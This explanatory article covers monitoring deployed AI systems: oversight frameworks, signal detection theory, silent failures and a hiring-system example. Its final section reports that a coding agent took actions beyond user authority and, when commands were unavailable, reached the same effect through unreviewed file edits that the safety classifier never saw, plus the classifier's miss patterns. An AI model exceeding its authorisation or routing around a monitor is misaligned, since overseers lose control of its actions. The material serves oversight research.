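# Monitoring AI systems whose signals are probabilistic, drifting or distributed

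## The overseer, the AI system and the signals between them

Monitoring an AI system means collecting and examining information about how it behaves while people rely on it, to find out whether it still works acceptably. The people responsible for a system rarely see its workings directly. For example, a company that uses software to rate job applicants sees the software through scores, warnings, error rates, logs and monthly summaries. Each of these is a signal, which is an observable piece of information that bears on whether the system is working acceptably. An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to watch these signals and to step in when the risks require it. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically falls either to experts in the relevant field, who can judge whether an output is right, or to people trained in how AI systems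 fail.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk on this requirement by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden. The developer determines suitable oversight measures, and the organisation that deploys the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act contains little about technical design, so it leaves largely open what overseers should see.

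### The framework and its two layers

*Challenges of Human Oversight* reports on a seminar held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, from 29 June to 4 July 2025. The 29 listed participants came from artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law. The seminar's main outcome was a general framework for human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out in full in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count as an overseer. An organisation therefore has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under the framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less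 likely and less severe.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people using it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and procedures used to monitor the task layer and intervene in it. Signals pass from the task layer to the oversight layer.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and an evaluation module, which was trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score between 0 and 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. All of this belongs to the task layer, as do the personnel department's rules. Poor audio is a known weakness of the system. It leads to poor transcripts, more so when the applicant's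 first language is not English, and a poor transcript can lower the score. The oversight layer therefore includes a tool that warns about audio quality and transcription errors, a dashboard with fairness measures, the people who read them, and the channels those people use to report to one another. The warning tool is an automated monitor, meaning software that scores or flags the behaviour of an AI system. A flag is a yes-or-no alarm, which usually goes off when a score crosses a threshold.

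The layers distinguish roles, and one person can have more than one. The hiring manager acts in the task layer when inviting applicants and in the oversight layer when deciding whether to believe a particular score.

So far the support for the framework is mostly conceptual. It has been made into a template and filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a design flaw, the risk that it would be unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible. The exercise did not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more faults.

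### Monitoring, testing and intervention

Developers also examine systems before release, often with the same measures that overseers use later, but the setting differs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places monitoring after a system has entered at least partial operation. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes monitoring as testing that continues while the system is in use.

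Testers and overseers also differ in their access to ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome against which to judge an output. A tester usually has it, but Rao and colleagues report that in live use it often arrives late, is expensive to obtain or never comes. In the hiring case, the ground truth is how well an applicant would do the job, and the company never learns this about the people it turns away. Overseers must then work from signals that stand in for the ground truth.

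Monitoring also differs from intervention, which means correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case upwards or retraining the system. The framework builds on requirements from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). An effective overseer needs knowledge of the relevant parts of the situation, enough power over the system and its effects, and intentions that fit the role. Signals help only with the knowledge. An overseer needs them to judge when to stop a system, but cannot prevent harm without the authority to stop it. Even with both, success is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues found mixed results in earlier research, where human operators caught errors by automated systems but people also accepted faulty outputs and overrode accurate ones.

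Gaube and colleagues join monitoring and intervention in a loop, which they model on a thermostat-like control system that adjusts its actions according to their effects. It has four steps:

1. **Monitor.** The overseer gathers signals from the task layer. The hiring manager sees a warning that the transcript of one interview contains many errors.
2. **Assess risk.** The overseer weighs the signals against the goals of oversight. How likely is it that the score understates this applicant, and what would follow if it did?
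3. **Decide.** The overseer chooses a response, which may be to do nothing. The manager decides to disregard the score.
4. **Intervene.** The overseer acts on the task layer, or alerts another group of overseers. The manager assesses the interview personally and reports the problem to the technicians.

The intervention changes the task layer, and the loop starts again with new signals, which may be hard to compare with earlier ones. If the technicians replace the transcription module, a warning level that meant "treat this score with care" last month may mean something else this month.

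The same loop runs at different speeds and for different purposes, and Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, the overseer watches single outputs as they occur and halts, changes or overrides them before they do harm. For example, the hiring manager ignores the fit score of an applicant whose recording is barely audible. In systemic oversight, the overseer watches the system's behaviour over many cases to prevent future harm. A technician might see one group of applicants' scores fall over several weeks and stop the evaluation module. In compliance oversight, the overseer enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might judge whether that fall in scores is a fairness problem and demand a remedy. The paper's formal definition places compliance oversight in real time, which fits poorly with its own cases, where compliance officers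 work largely from reports, scheduled audits and notices of incidents.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides the field differently. It reserves the word "control" for operational measures that people take before or during use to prevent failures, while "oversight" happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. The hiring manager who overrides a score on the spot therefore exercises control, and the auditor who reviews last year's scores exercises oversight. The AI Act is closer to Gaube and colleagues, since on Lauber-Rönsberg's account its oversight takes place during use and includes the power to stop a system or override its output. Under either definition, overseers must be able to detect failures, which Manheim and Homewood call the fundamental requirement of oversight. Neither a live operator nor an audit of past logs meets this requirement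 if nobody can tell from the record what went wrong.

### Three preconditions of successful monitoring

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a detection problem. They draw on signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell real events from noise. Overseers gather evidence from the task layer until it warrants an intervention. This works only if three conditions hold.

The information must be available to the overseer. A signal is of little use to them if it never leaves the module that produced it, arrives after the decision, or is split across several systems. For example, a transcription warning that reaches the hiring manager a day after the rejection letters go out can't help with real-time oversight, though a technician may still learn from it. Useful signals include departures from the expected spread of outputs, breaches of rules in the field concerned, valid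 estimates of confidence, and signs that current cases differ from the training data.

The overseer must also notice the information. A badly designed screen, too little time, tiredness or poor training can cause a person to miss a warning in plain view. Alerts and sensible prioritization can help to manage information overload.

Lastly, the overseer must interpret the signals correctly, weighing them together to judge how likely and how serious a problem is. Prior beliefs, experience and the expected consequences of a mistake all influence this judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a case in which everything except interpretation has gone well. An overseer finds that a hiring system selects 30 per cent of female candidates and 40 per cent of male candidates. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness.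 But if there were only ten women and ten men, selecting one more woman would have closed the gap. The developer's documentation may define such a ratio as unfair, but the overseer will often have discretion over whether to judge it so, and it is an open question whether the developer's definition binds the overseer at all.

The order of these preconditions has a practical consequence, because each depends on the one before. In symbols, for a given fault:

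P(fault recognised) = P(available) × P(detected, given available) × P(interpreted correctly, given detected)

Gaube and colleagues give no numbers for the steps, but in an invented example where each of the three succeeds nine times in ten, the overseer recognises about 73 per cent of faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Better training can raise the success rates of the last two steps, but it does not help with a fault that leaves no available signal.

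### Four difficult properties of signals

Much of the difficulty in overseeing AI systems comes from their signals. Gaube and colleagues write that overseers of AI often face probabilistic, changing signals instead of the deterministic ones that older automation gave. Signals may also drift, appear only in aggregate, or be scattered across a system's components.

A signal is probabilistic when it changes the odds that something is wrong but does not prove it either way. One example is the error rate of a transcript. Calculating it exactly requires a correct transcript for comparison, which is normally unavailable in live use, so a warning tool has to estimate it. Some applicants whose transcripts have a high estimated error rate will still have received a fair score.

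Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. It can change a signal's values, what a given value means, or both. If applicants buy better microphones, audio warnings will become rarer, although the software may be no better at transcribing unfamiliar accents.

An aggregate signal exists only in a statistic over many steps, cases or users, each of which may look normal. A distributed signal is split across different components, logs or agents, and someone must join the parts before anyone can read it. A person who looks at one record at a time can miss both kinds, so they are easy to confuse. Two failures of the hiring system show how they differ.

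Suppose the system leads to invitations for 40 per cent of men and 38 per cent of equally qualified women. This bias can't be seen in any single rejection, because men with scores similar to each rejected woman's are also rejected. With 100 applicants from each group, the expected gap is two people, well within chance variation. With 10,000 from each group, it is 200 people, nearly three times the typical chance variation of about 70. The bias is an aggregate signal that can be detected only over thousands of decisions.

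A single case can be enough to show a distributed signal. Suppose an applicant's connection falters in the middle of an interview. The video platform logs two minutes of degraded sound, the transcription system logs low confidence for one passage, and the evaluation module logs a fit score of 41 per cent. None of these entries would cause alarm by itself, because faltering connections, uncertain transcriptions and scores of 41 are all common. When the entries are joined by applicant and time, they show that the score is based on an answer that never reached the evaluation module intact.

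Detecting an aggregate signal, such as a bias of two percentage points, requires many scores and a fair comparison between groups. Tracing one applicant through all three logs will not reveal it. Explaining what happened to that applicant involves a distributed signal, so the overseer needs a shared identifier and access to every log rather than more scores. The word "distributed" can also describe an aggregate signal in the sense used above, as when Rao and colleagues quote a concern about harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". They list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a separate obstacle.

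Current tools often do not combine signals from different parts of a system. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) examined 94 academic and practitioner sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found none that covers an entire production system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) similarly describes tools that often monitor different parts of the pipeline in isolation.

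The four properties can occur together. For example, a bias against one group may be so small that detecting it takes thousands of cases, may depend on uncertain transcripts whose quality is recorded in a separate log, and may grow as the mix of applicants changes. No overseer can read everything such a system records, so someone has to decide which signals to provide and whether to represent each one as a number, a category, a trend, a comparison, a summary or the raw record. Gaube and colleagues leave this as an open challenge and add that the answer must vary with which part of the task layer is being observed, the overseer's role, and the risk profile, meaning how likely, severe, fast and reversible the possible harms are. Practitioners have the same difficulty. One participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and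 how."

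## Why learned systems are harder to monitor than deterministic automation

Deterministic automation is machinery or software that follows fixed rules, so the same input in the same state always leads to the same output. Payroll programs work this way, as do the controllers in many industrial plants. A learned system gets its behaviour from data instead. Its developers choose a type of model and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit a set of examples. The argument that learned systems are harder to monitor has five premises:

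1. Deterministic automation has a specification, which is a statement of what it should do, and a sensor or rule can register a departure from it.
2. A learned system has no complete specification of the right output for each input.
3. A learned system can give different outputs for the same input.
4. The right output can change while the code stays the same.
5. A learned system can go wrong without raising an error.

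If these premises are true, an overseer who could once read a fault off an instrument must now infer it from evidence. But each has exceptions, and operators of power stations and aircraft often had to infer faults too.

### Faults with and without a specification

A system is at fault exactly when it returns an output that its specification does not permit for the given input. Suppose the hiring system has a rule that excludes any application received after a deadline. The specification then permits only one output for each application, either "accept" or "exclude", so a second program can check each decision against the arrival time and list every fault.

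The overseer can't make this comparison for the evaluation module's fit scores. The module is meant to predict who will do the job well, but knowing that purpose isn't enough to determine whether 64 per cent is the right score for the next applicant. The overseer can only estimate P(fault | E), the probability of a fault given evidence E, such as a warning about the transcript.

Developers could not write the missing specification just by taking more care, because organisations tend to use learned models for tasks where nobody can write the rule. A rule good enough to check every output would often be good enough to do the task. The exceptions are tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. For example, a simple program can find clashes in a timetable, however the timetable was made.

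Developers can also write partial specifications. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from the academic year 2021–2022 with 18 engineers responsible for machine-learning models in live use. The engineers came in equal numbers from small, medium and large companies and worked on applications such as self-driving vehicles, banking and advertising. Nine of them described continuous checks on the data going into their models or the predictions coming out, such as limits on values or on the share of missing entries. One engineer, who worked on a customer-support chatbot, blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time, because the model might invent a business's opening hours. Checks like these catch malformed or forbidden outputs but can miss plausible errors. For example, a limit on values would reject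 a fit score of 140 per cent but accept a score of 41 for an applicant who deserved 70.

Four interviewees discussed service-level objectives, which are commitments to a minimum standard of performance. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must be 95 per cent accurate and is broken by definition if it isn't. This is a counterexample to the claim that learned systems lack specifications, but the specification covers a collection of outputs. The classifier can mislabel five images in every hundred and still meet the target, so one wrong label doesn't breach it.

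Measuring accuracy also requires correct labels. Six interviewees said labels often arrived late, and an engineer in finance reported a delay of at least two weeks. One organisation hired freelancers to label about 20 data points a day. Suppose a classifier's accuracy fell from 95 to 90 per cent and its overseers had 20 labels a day. They would have found an average of one error a day before the fall, and would still find no more than one on about 39 per cent of days after it (0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39).

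### Repeated inputs and changing answers

An engineer who suspects a fault in a deterministic program can run the same input from the same state and watch the fault recur. This may fail with a generative system, which usually draws its output partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular question in 2 per cent of attempts. The probability of seeing the fault at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so an overseer needs 35 attempts for an even chance of seeing it and 149 for a 95 per cent chance. Five attempts would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time, so five safe answers are only weak evidence that the fault is absent.

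Some learned systems are deterministic. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023) contrasts software that performs the same way on every use with AI that relies on probabilistic reasoning. This contrast does not separate probabilistic reasoning from random output. A model can calculate a probability and return the same figure every time, as the evaluation module might, or it can draw its output at random. Only random output stops an overseer from reproducing a fault at will.

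Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Cummings gives the example of a system that relies on old training images and labels a school as a weapons facility. Fixed rules also go out of date. A payroll program that uses last year's tax rate will pay everyone the wrong amount, but the tax authority publishes the new rate and its effective date, so the employer can correct the rule. An organization that screens applicants with a learned system gets no such notice when the traits that predicted success among earlier applicants stop predicting it.

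The model often changes too, because organisations retrain it on new data. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months. None reported a scientific procedure for setting the interval, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind". A cybersecurity engineer said their team retrained daily so that poor performance would not last longer than a day. Frequent retraining can keep a model current, but what overseers learned about the model last month may no longer be true.

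### Silent failure

A silent failure is one that harms users or the organisation without causing an explicit software error. Operators of ordinary software mainly monitor its response time, availability, throughput and error rate. Naveed and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that a machine-learning system can look healthy on all of these measures while its predictions become less accurate or less fair. For a whole year, the hiring system could return a score between 0 and 100 for every applicant within seconds, even though the scores were useless.

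In one case from the Berkeley interviews, a field of unstructured data lacked half of its values for a "long time". In another, the system filled gaps in its data with a corrupted default value. Four engineers mentioned accidentally flipping the labels in a classifier, so that the model learned each category under the other's name. An engineer who worked on self-driving vehicles recalled a change to the training code that swapped two variables. Training accuracy was high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to notice it while reading the code.

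Conventional software can also fail silently. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula can produce plausible totals for years. An auditor who suspects an error can compare the formula with the rule it should implement, but a trained model contains no formula that an auditor could read in the same way. The swapped variables were an ordinary programming mistake, but machine learning made it harder to see because training still produced a model that scored well.

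Engineers add alerts to detect such failures, but they must then decide what should trigger them. One told Shankar and colleagues that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the conditions that trigger an alert. Staff turnover makes this harder, because newcomers may not understand why a former colleague chose a particular limit. False alarms were common. An engineer working on recommender systems estimated that 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action and could recall only one critical alert in years. Another said that new engineers "freak out" during their first two turns on call, so they follow an experienced colleague until they know the patterns. Experienced engineers could learn something even from false alarms, but people who receive too many tend to silence alerts and may then miss a real fall in performance.

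### Three Mile Island and the objection from older automation

The main objection to this argument is that it overstates how easy deterministic automation is to monitor. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel was wired to the electrical command sent to the valve, not to the valve's position. It went out when the control system sent the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted. The pipe behind the relief valve was hot, which pointed to a leak, but the operators had got used to high readings there because of an earlier leak.

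The stuck valve clearly departed from the plant's specification, but the operators could not read the fault off the panel. They had to infer it from conflicting evidence, and they misdiagnosed it.

Four years later the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper on the people who supervise automatic control. According to Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, its main point is that automation makes the human's job more crucial and more difficult, the opposite of what many engineers expect. Operators need more skill to understand the automation, yet they lose skill because they practise less. Bainbridge also described a kind of silent failure, in which an automatic controller hides a developing problem by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. She doubted that a person could check in real time whether a computer was following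 its rules correctly, since the computer takes more factors into account and works faster. She thought the person could only judge whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable.

Later research supports the objection. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which complex flight automation startled even well-trained pilots. In another study, air traffic controllers were better at detecting conflicts between aircraft without an unreliable aid than with it. Endsley cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which the pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing.

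This evidence shows that overseers of older automation also had to infer faults that their instruments did not show directly, so the need for inference does not by itself set learned systems apart. Noisy signals, hidden modes, opaque machinery and misleading indicators are all old problems, but they are more severe in learned systems. Even the random variation in a chatbot's answers roughly resembles the fluctuation in some sensor readings.

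Unlike the valve at Three Mile Island, the hiring system's evaluation module has no specification of its correct output. The engineers knew whether the valve should have been open or closed, and a sensor on it could have shown which it was. The US nuclear regulator later required plants to have a direct indication of valve position. Nobody could fit a comparable instrument to the evaluation module, because when the module predicts an applicant's future work, there is nothing yet to measure that would show whether the prediction is correct. Physical laws also connect a plant's signals. Hot coolant that escapes through a valve heats the pipe behind it, whatever the control panel shows. An overseer of the hiring system has no such law for deducing a correct score from the other signals.

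A model's stated confidence in its output is similar to the light at Three Mile Island, in that both come from the system being monitored and neither measures the result.

A specification also partly addresses Bainbridge's doubt about human checking, because a second program can apply it when a person is too slow to verify a computer's decisions. The program that checks a learned system is often a learned model too, and it makes its own mistakes. Two engineers in the Berkeley study described arrangements like this. One used models to estimate the quality of contractors' labels. The other's company was developing a model to decide which alerts its engineers should see, based on how often they had acted on similar alerts.

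Learned systems seem to differ in kind from deterministic automation in two ways. They have no specification for single outputs, and the right answer can change without anyone announcing it. These differences are clearest for predictions and judgements, such as fit scores. They are less clear for systems that recognise physical things, because whether a person is standing in the road is a fact that another observer can often see at the time.

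### What human-factors research still explains

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines for them. Endsley argues that its main findings on automation apply equally to AI. People who watch an automated system tend to lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. She attributes this to poor displays, lapses in vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement. These causes remain whether engineers program the system's behaviour or train it from data.

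Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation people add to a system, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. If this is right, a hiring manager who has seen 500 sensible scores in a row is less likely to catch the next bad one than a manager whose system fails every week.

She also describes problems that learning adds. People predict a machine's behaviour with a mental model, their internal picture of how it works. A learned system has no distinct rules for them to discover, so they build the picture from experience, often incorrectly. If the system then changes, they may not know that their picture is out of date.

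Overseers may not notice when their understanding is poor and they need to pay closer attention, because people are bad at judging their own awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's actual awareness and their own estimates of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported greater complacency and 21 per cent reported relying on it too much. These figures are self-reported, so they are better evidence of drivers' conflicting beliefs than of an actual loss of attention.

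Endsley's remarks on the limited intelligence of AI describe systems of early 2023 and are now out of date. Her argument about oversight does not depend on them, because the automation conundrum implies that more capable systems are harder to oversee.

Cummings distinguishes AI from older automation by its sources of uncertainty. Every system faces uncertainty from its environment, such as the weather, and from human behaviour. AI adds a third source, "blind spots", which are inputs that the model handles badly because they differ from its training data, sometimes only slightly. Engineers have long tested for bad weather and human error, but Cummings finds no agreement on how to test for blind spots. Her paper is a perspective article that presents no new data and mainly sets out research problems.

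Cummings's main case combines old and new problems. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while an inattentive safety driver sat behind the wheel. The car's vision system had struggled to identify a potential threat, a new kind of blind spot. But its designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when this happened, and they had not built the car to detect a distracted driver. Cummings holds that these two decisions led directly to the death. A control-room engineer of the 1980s would have recognised both mistakes. The safety driver never received a signal that the car could have supplied, and the design relied on constant attention from a person with little to do.

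### The NIST workshops and their six categories

The Berkeley interviews took place before generative AI came into wide use. A March 2026 study by Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers later systems and a broader group of practitioners. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. They also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87.

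The team drafted monitoring categories from the first 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and revised them in response to comments from the workshops. The table applies the six final categories to the hiring system.

| Category | What overseers want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do fit scores still predict performance in the job? |
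| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Do transcripts arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Are the outputs clear and useful to people? | Do managers understand what a score means? |
| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | Can applicants raise their scores with a trick? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and standards? | Does the company keep the records it must keep? |
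| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects does the system have? | Do many employers now reject the same people? |

Operational monitoring most resembles conventional software monitoring, and it was among the categories that participants and papers discussed least. The missing specification matters most for functionality, where participants were more troubled by how to monitor than by what to monitor. They lacked good ground truth and asked how to establish a baseline, how far a system could depart from it before someone should act, and how to tell that a model had gone stale. For compliance, they mostly asked what to monitor. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

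Both studies are good evidence that practitioners face the difficulties described above, but weaker evidence that these difficulties are greater than with conventional automation, because neither study included a comparison group of people who oversee it. The Berkeley study found its first interviewees through the researchers' professional networks, and the smaller NIST workshops were by invitation. The NIST organisers worked from notes, chat logs and shared documents rather than recordings. Their counts measure how often a subject came up, which may differ from how often it causes trouble in practice.

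Rao and colleagues also list the variability of models' results as an obstacle to every category of monitoring. One participant said that measuring and recording the uncertainty in monitoring was "extremely important and underappreciated", and that in practice people ignored it.

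## Probabilistic signals: what a score or a flag tells an overseer

Signal detection theory can be used to measure the uncertainty that practitioners tend to ignore. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, partly to describe how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise. It applies both to a person who reads a system's outputs and to an automated monitor that scores them. The theory has separate measures for how well an observer tells faulty outputs from acceptable ones and how readily the observer raises an alarm.

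### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the warning tool in the hiring system scores every transcript, and a higher score is stronger evidence of serious errors. Bad transcripts tend to score higher than good ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a good transcript of a noisy recording may score higher than a bad transcript of a clear one. The tool raises a flag whenever a score exceeds a threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. There are four possible results:

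| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty output** | Hit | Miss |
| **Acceptable output** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs that the monitor flags, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. F differs from the share of flags that are false, which can be far higher.

In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of each group form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′ (pronounced "d prime"). If t is the distance from the peak of the acceptable outputs to the criterion, then:

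F = 1 − Φ(t)

H = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and a flag carries no information. If d′ is 1 and the criterion lies midway between the peaks, the monitor catches 69 per cent of faults and flags 31 per cent of acceptable outputs. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of faults and flags 1 per cent of acceptable outputs has a d′ of about 3.6 (1.28 + 2.33).

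Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) but leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged. To raise d′, developers must give the monitor better evidence or improve its use of the evidence it has. Real scores rarely form two bell curves of equal width, so a d′ calculated from one pair of rates is an approximation.

### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human overseers. They use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting both. An overseer's sensitivity is how well they can detect errors, and their response bias is how inclined they are to report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

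Two hiring managers might miss the same number of inaccurate fit scores for different reasons. One can't tell an inaccurate score from an accurate one, while the other notices the signs but rarely objects, perhaps because every objection requires a written justification. Training might help the first manager, but the second needs a simpler procedure. Langer and colleagues group the factors that affect both the ability to spot errors and the willingness to object into features of the task, the system and the person. Their framework is theoretical, and they leave much of the testing to future research.

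The theory is easy to apply to inaccuracy because a correct answer exists, even if the overseer learns it late or never. To apply it to unfairness, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the system invites exactly those 90 people. An overseer flags the gap between the invitation rates of 50 and 40 per cent. The flag is a hit if fairness requires equal invitation rates, but a false alarm if it requires equal treatment of equally qualified people. The same flags can therefore give the overseer a high d′ by one standard and a d′ close to zero by another.

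### Why most flags can be false

Even a monitor with a high d′ can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 50 are faulty. The base rate, or share of answers that are faulty, is 0.05 per cent. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones.

- It flags 45 of the 50 faulty answers.
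- It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,950 acceptable answers.
- Of the roughly 1,045 flags, 45 are right, which is 4.3 per cent.

In general, with base rate p:

P(fault | flag) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Only 4.3 per cent of the monitor's flags are right, though an overseer told that its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent might expect 99 per cent to be. Acceptable answers outnumber faulty ones by 1,999 to 1, so the 1 per cent of acceptable answers that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the faulty answers the monitor catches.

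The flags are still useful. An overseer who read 1,045 answers at random would find about 0.5 faults on average, compared with 45 in the same number of flagged answers. But at three minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 52 hours of work a day, so the company would have to limit how many flags reach its overseers.

For half the flags to be right while the monitor still catches 90 per cent of faults, it could raise only 45 false alarms among 99,950 acceptable answers. That rate, about 0.045 per cent, is less than a twentieth of the original and would require a d′ of about 4.6. Without an increase in d′, the company can only raise the criterion and accept more misses, as the following table shows for a d′ of 3.6.

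| Criterion t | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Share of flags that are right | Faults missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 6,727 | 0.7% | 1 |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 1,045 | 4.3% | 5 |
| 3.00 | 0.13% | 171 | 21% | 14 |
| 3.45 | 0.028% | 56 | 50% | 22 |

The monitor separates faulty answers from acceptable ones equally well in every row. The best row depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

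### A language model as the monitor

Developers now use language models to judge the behaviour of other AI systems. One published example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. The agent originally asked users to approve its commands, and they accepted 93 per cent of the requests. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model reviews the commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised.

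Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on actions. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the model examines the same evidence again and reasons about it before answering. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

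| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions, much as a higher criterion would. It also seems to improve sensitivity, since the rates on the real actions imply a d′ of about 2.9 for the filter alone and 3.6 for both stages.

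The share of blocked actions that are dangerous depends on both these rates and how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If one action in 2,000 were dangerous, about 9 per cent of blocks would be right, compared with about 68 per cent if one in 100 were. False alarms also accumulate over a session. If the classifier reviews 100 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33 per cent (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Anthropic limits the disruption from each false alarm by letting the agent try a safer approach after a block. The user has to step in only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total.

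The miss rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions (17 per cent), which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

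In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier's accuracy also depends on its input. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and the results of the agent's commands. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

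The same monitor can perform very differently on other tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but what the agent could touch, or how much damage was tolerable, was deliberately left open. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that exceeded the user's authority.

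Part of the cause was that the classifier did not receive every action. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without review, and 36.8 per cent of the actions were such edits. When a command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file. No improvement to the classifier could have caught these edits.

Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Its hit rate of 29.7 per cent was therefore slightly lower than its false-alarm rate, so d′ was about zero and a block on these tasks gave almost no information about whether the action was dangerous.

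Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the workloads were so different. Their benchmark contains only hard cases, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The comparison still shows that d′ depends on both the monitor and the workload, so an organisation that deploys a monitor cannot assume that the developer's error rates apply to its own cases.

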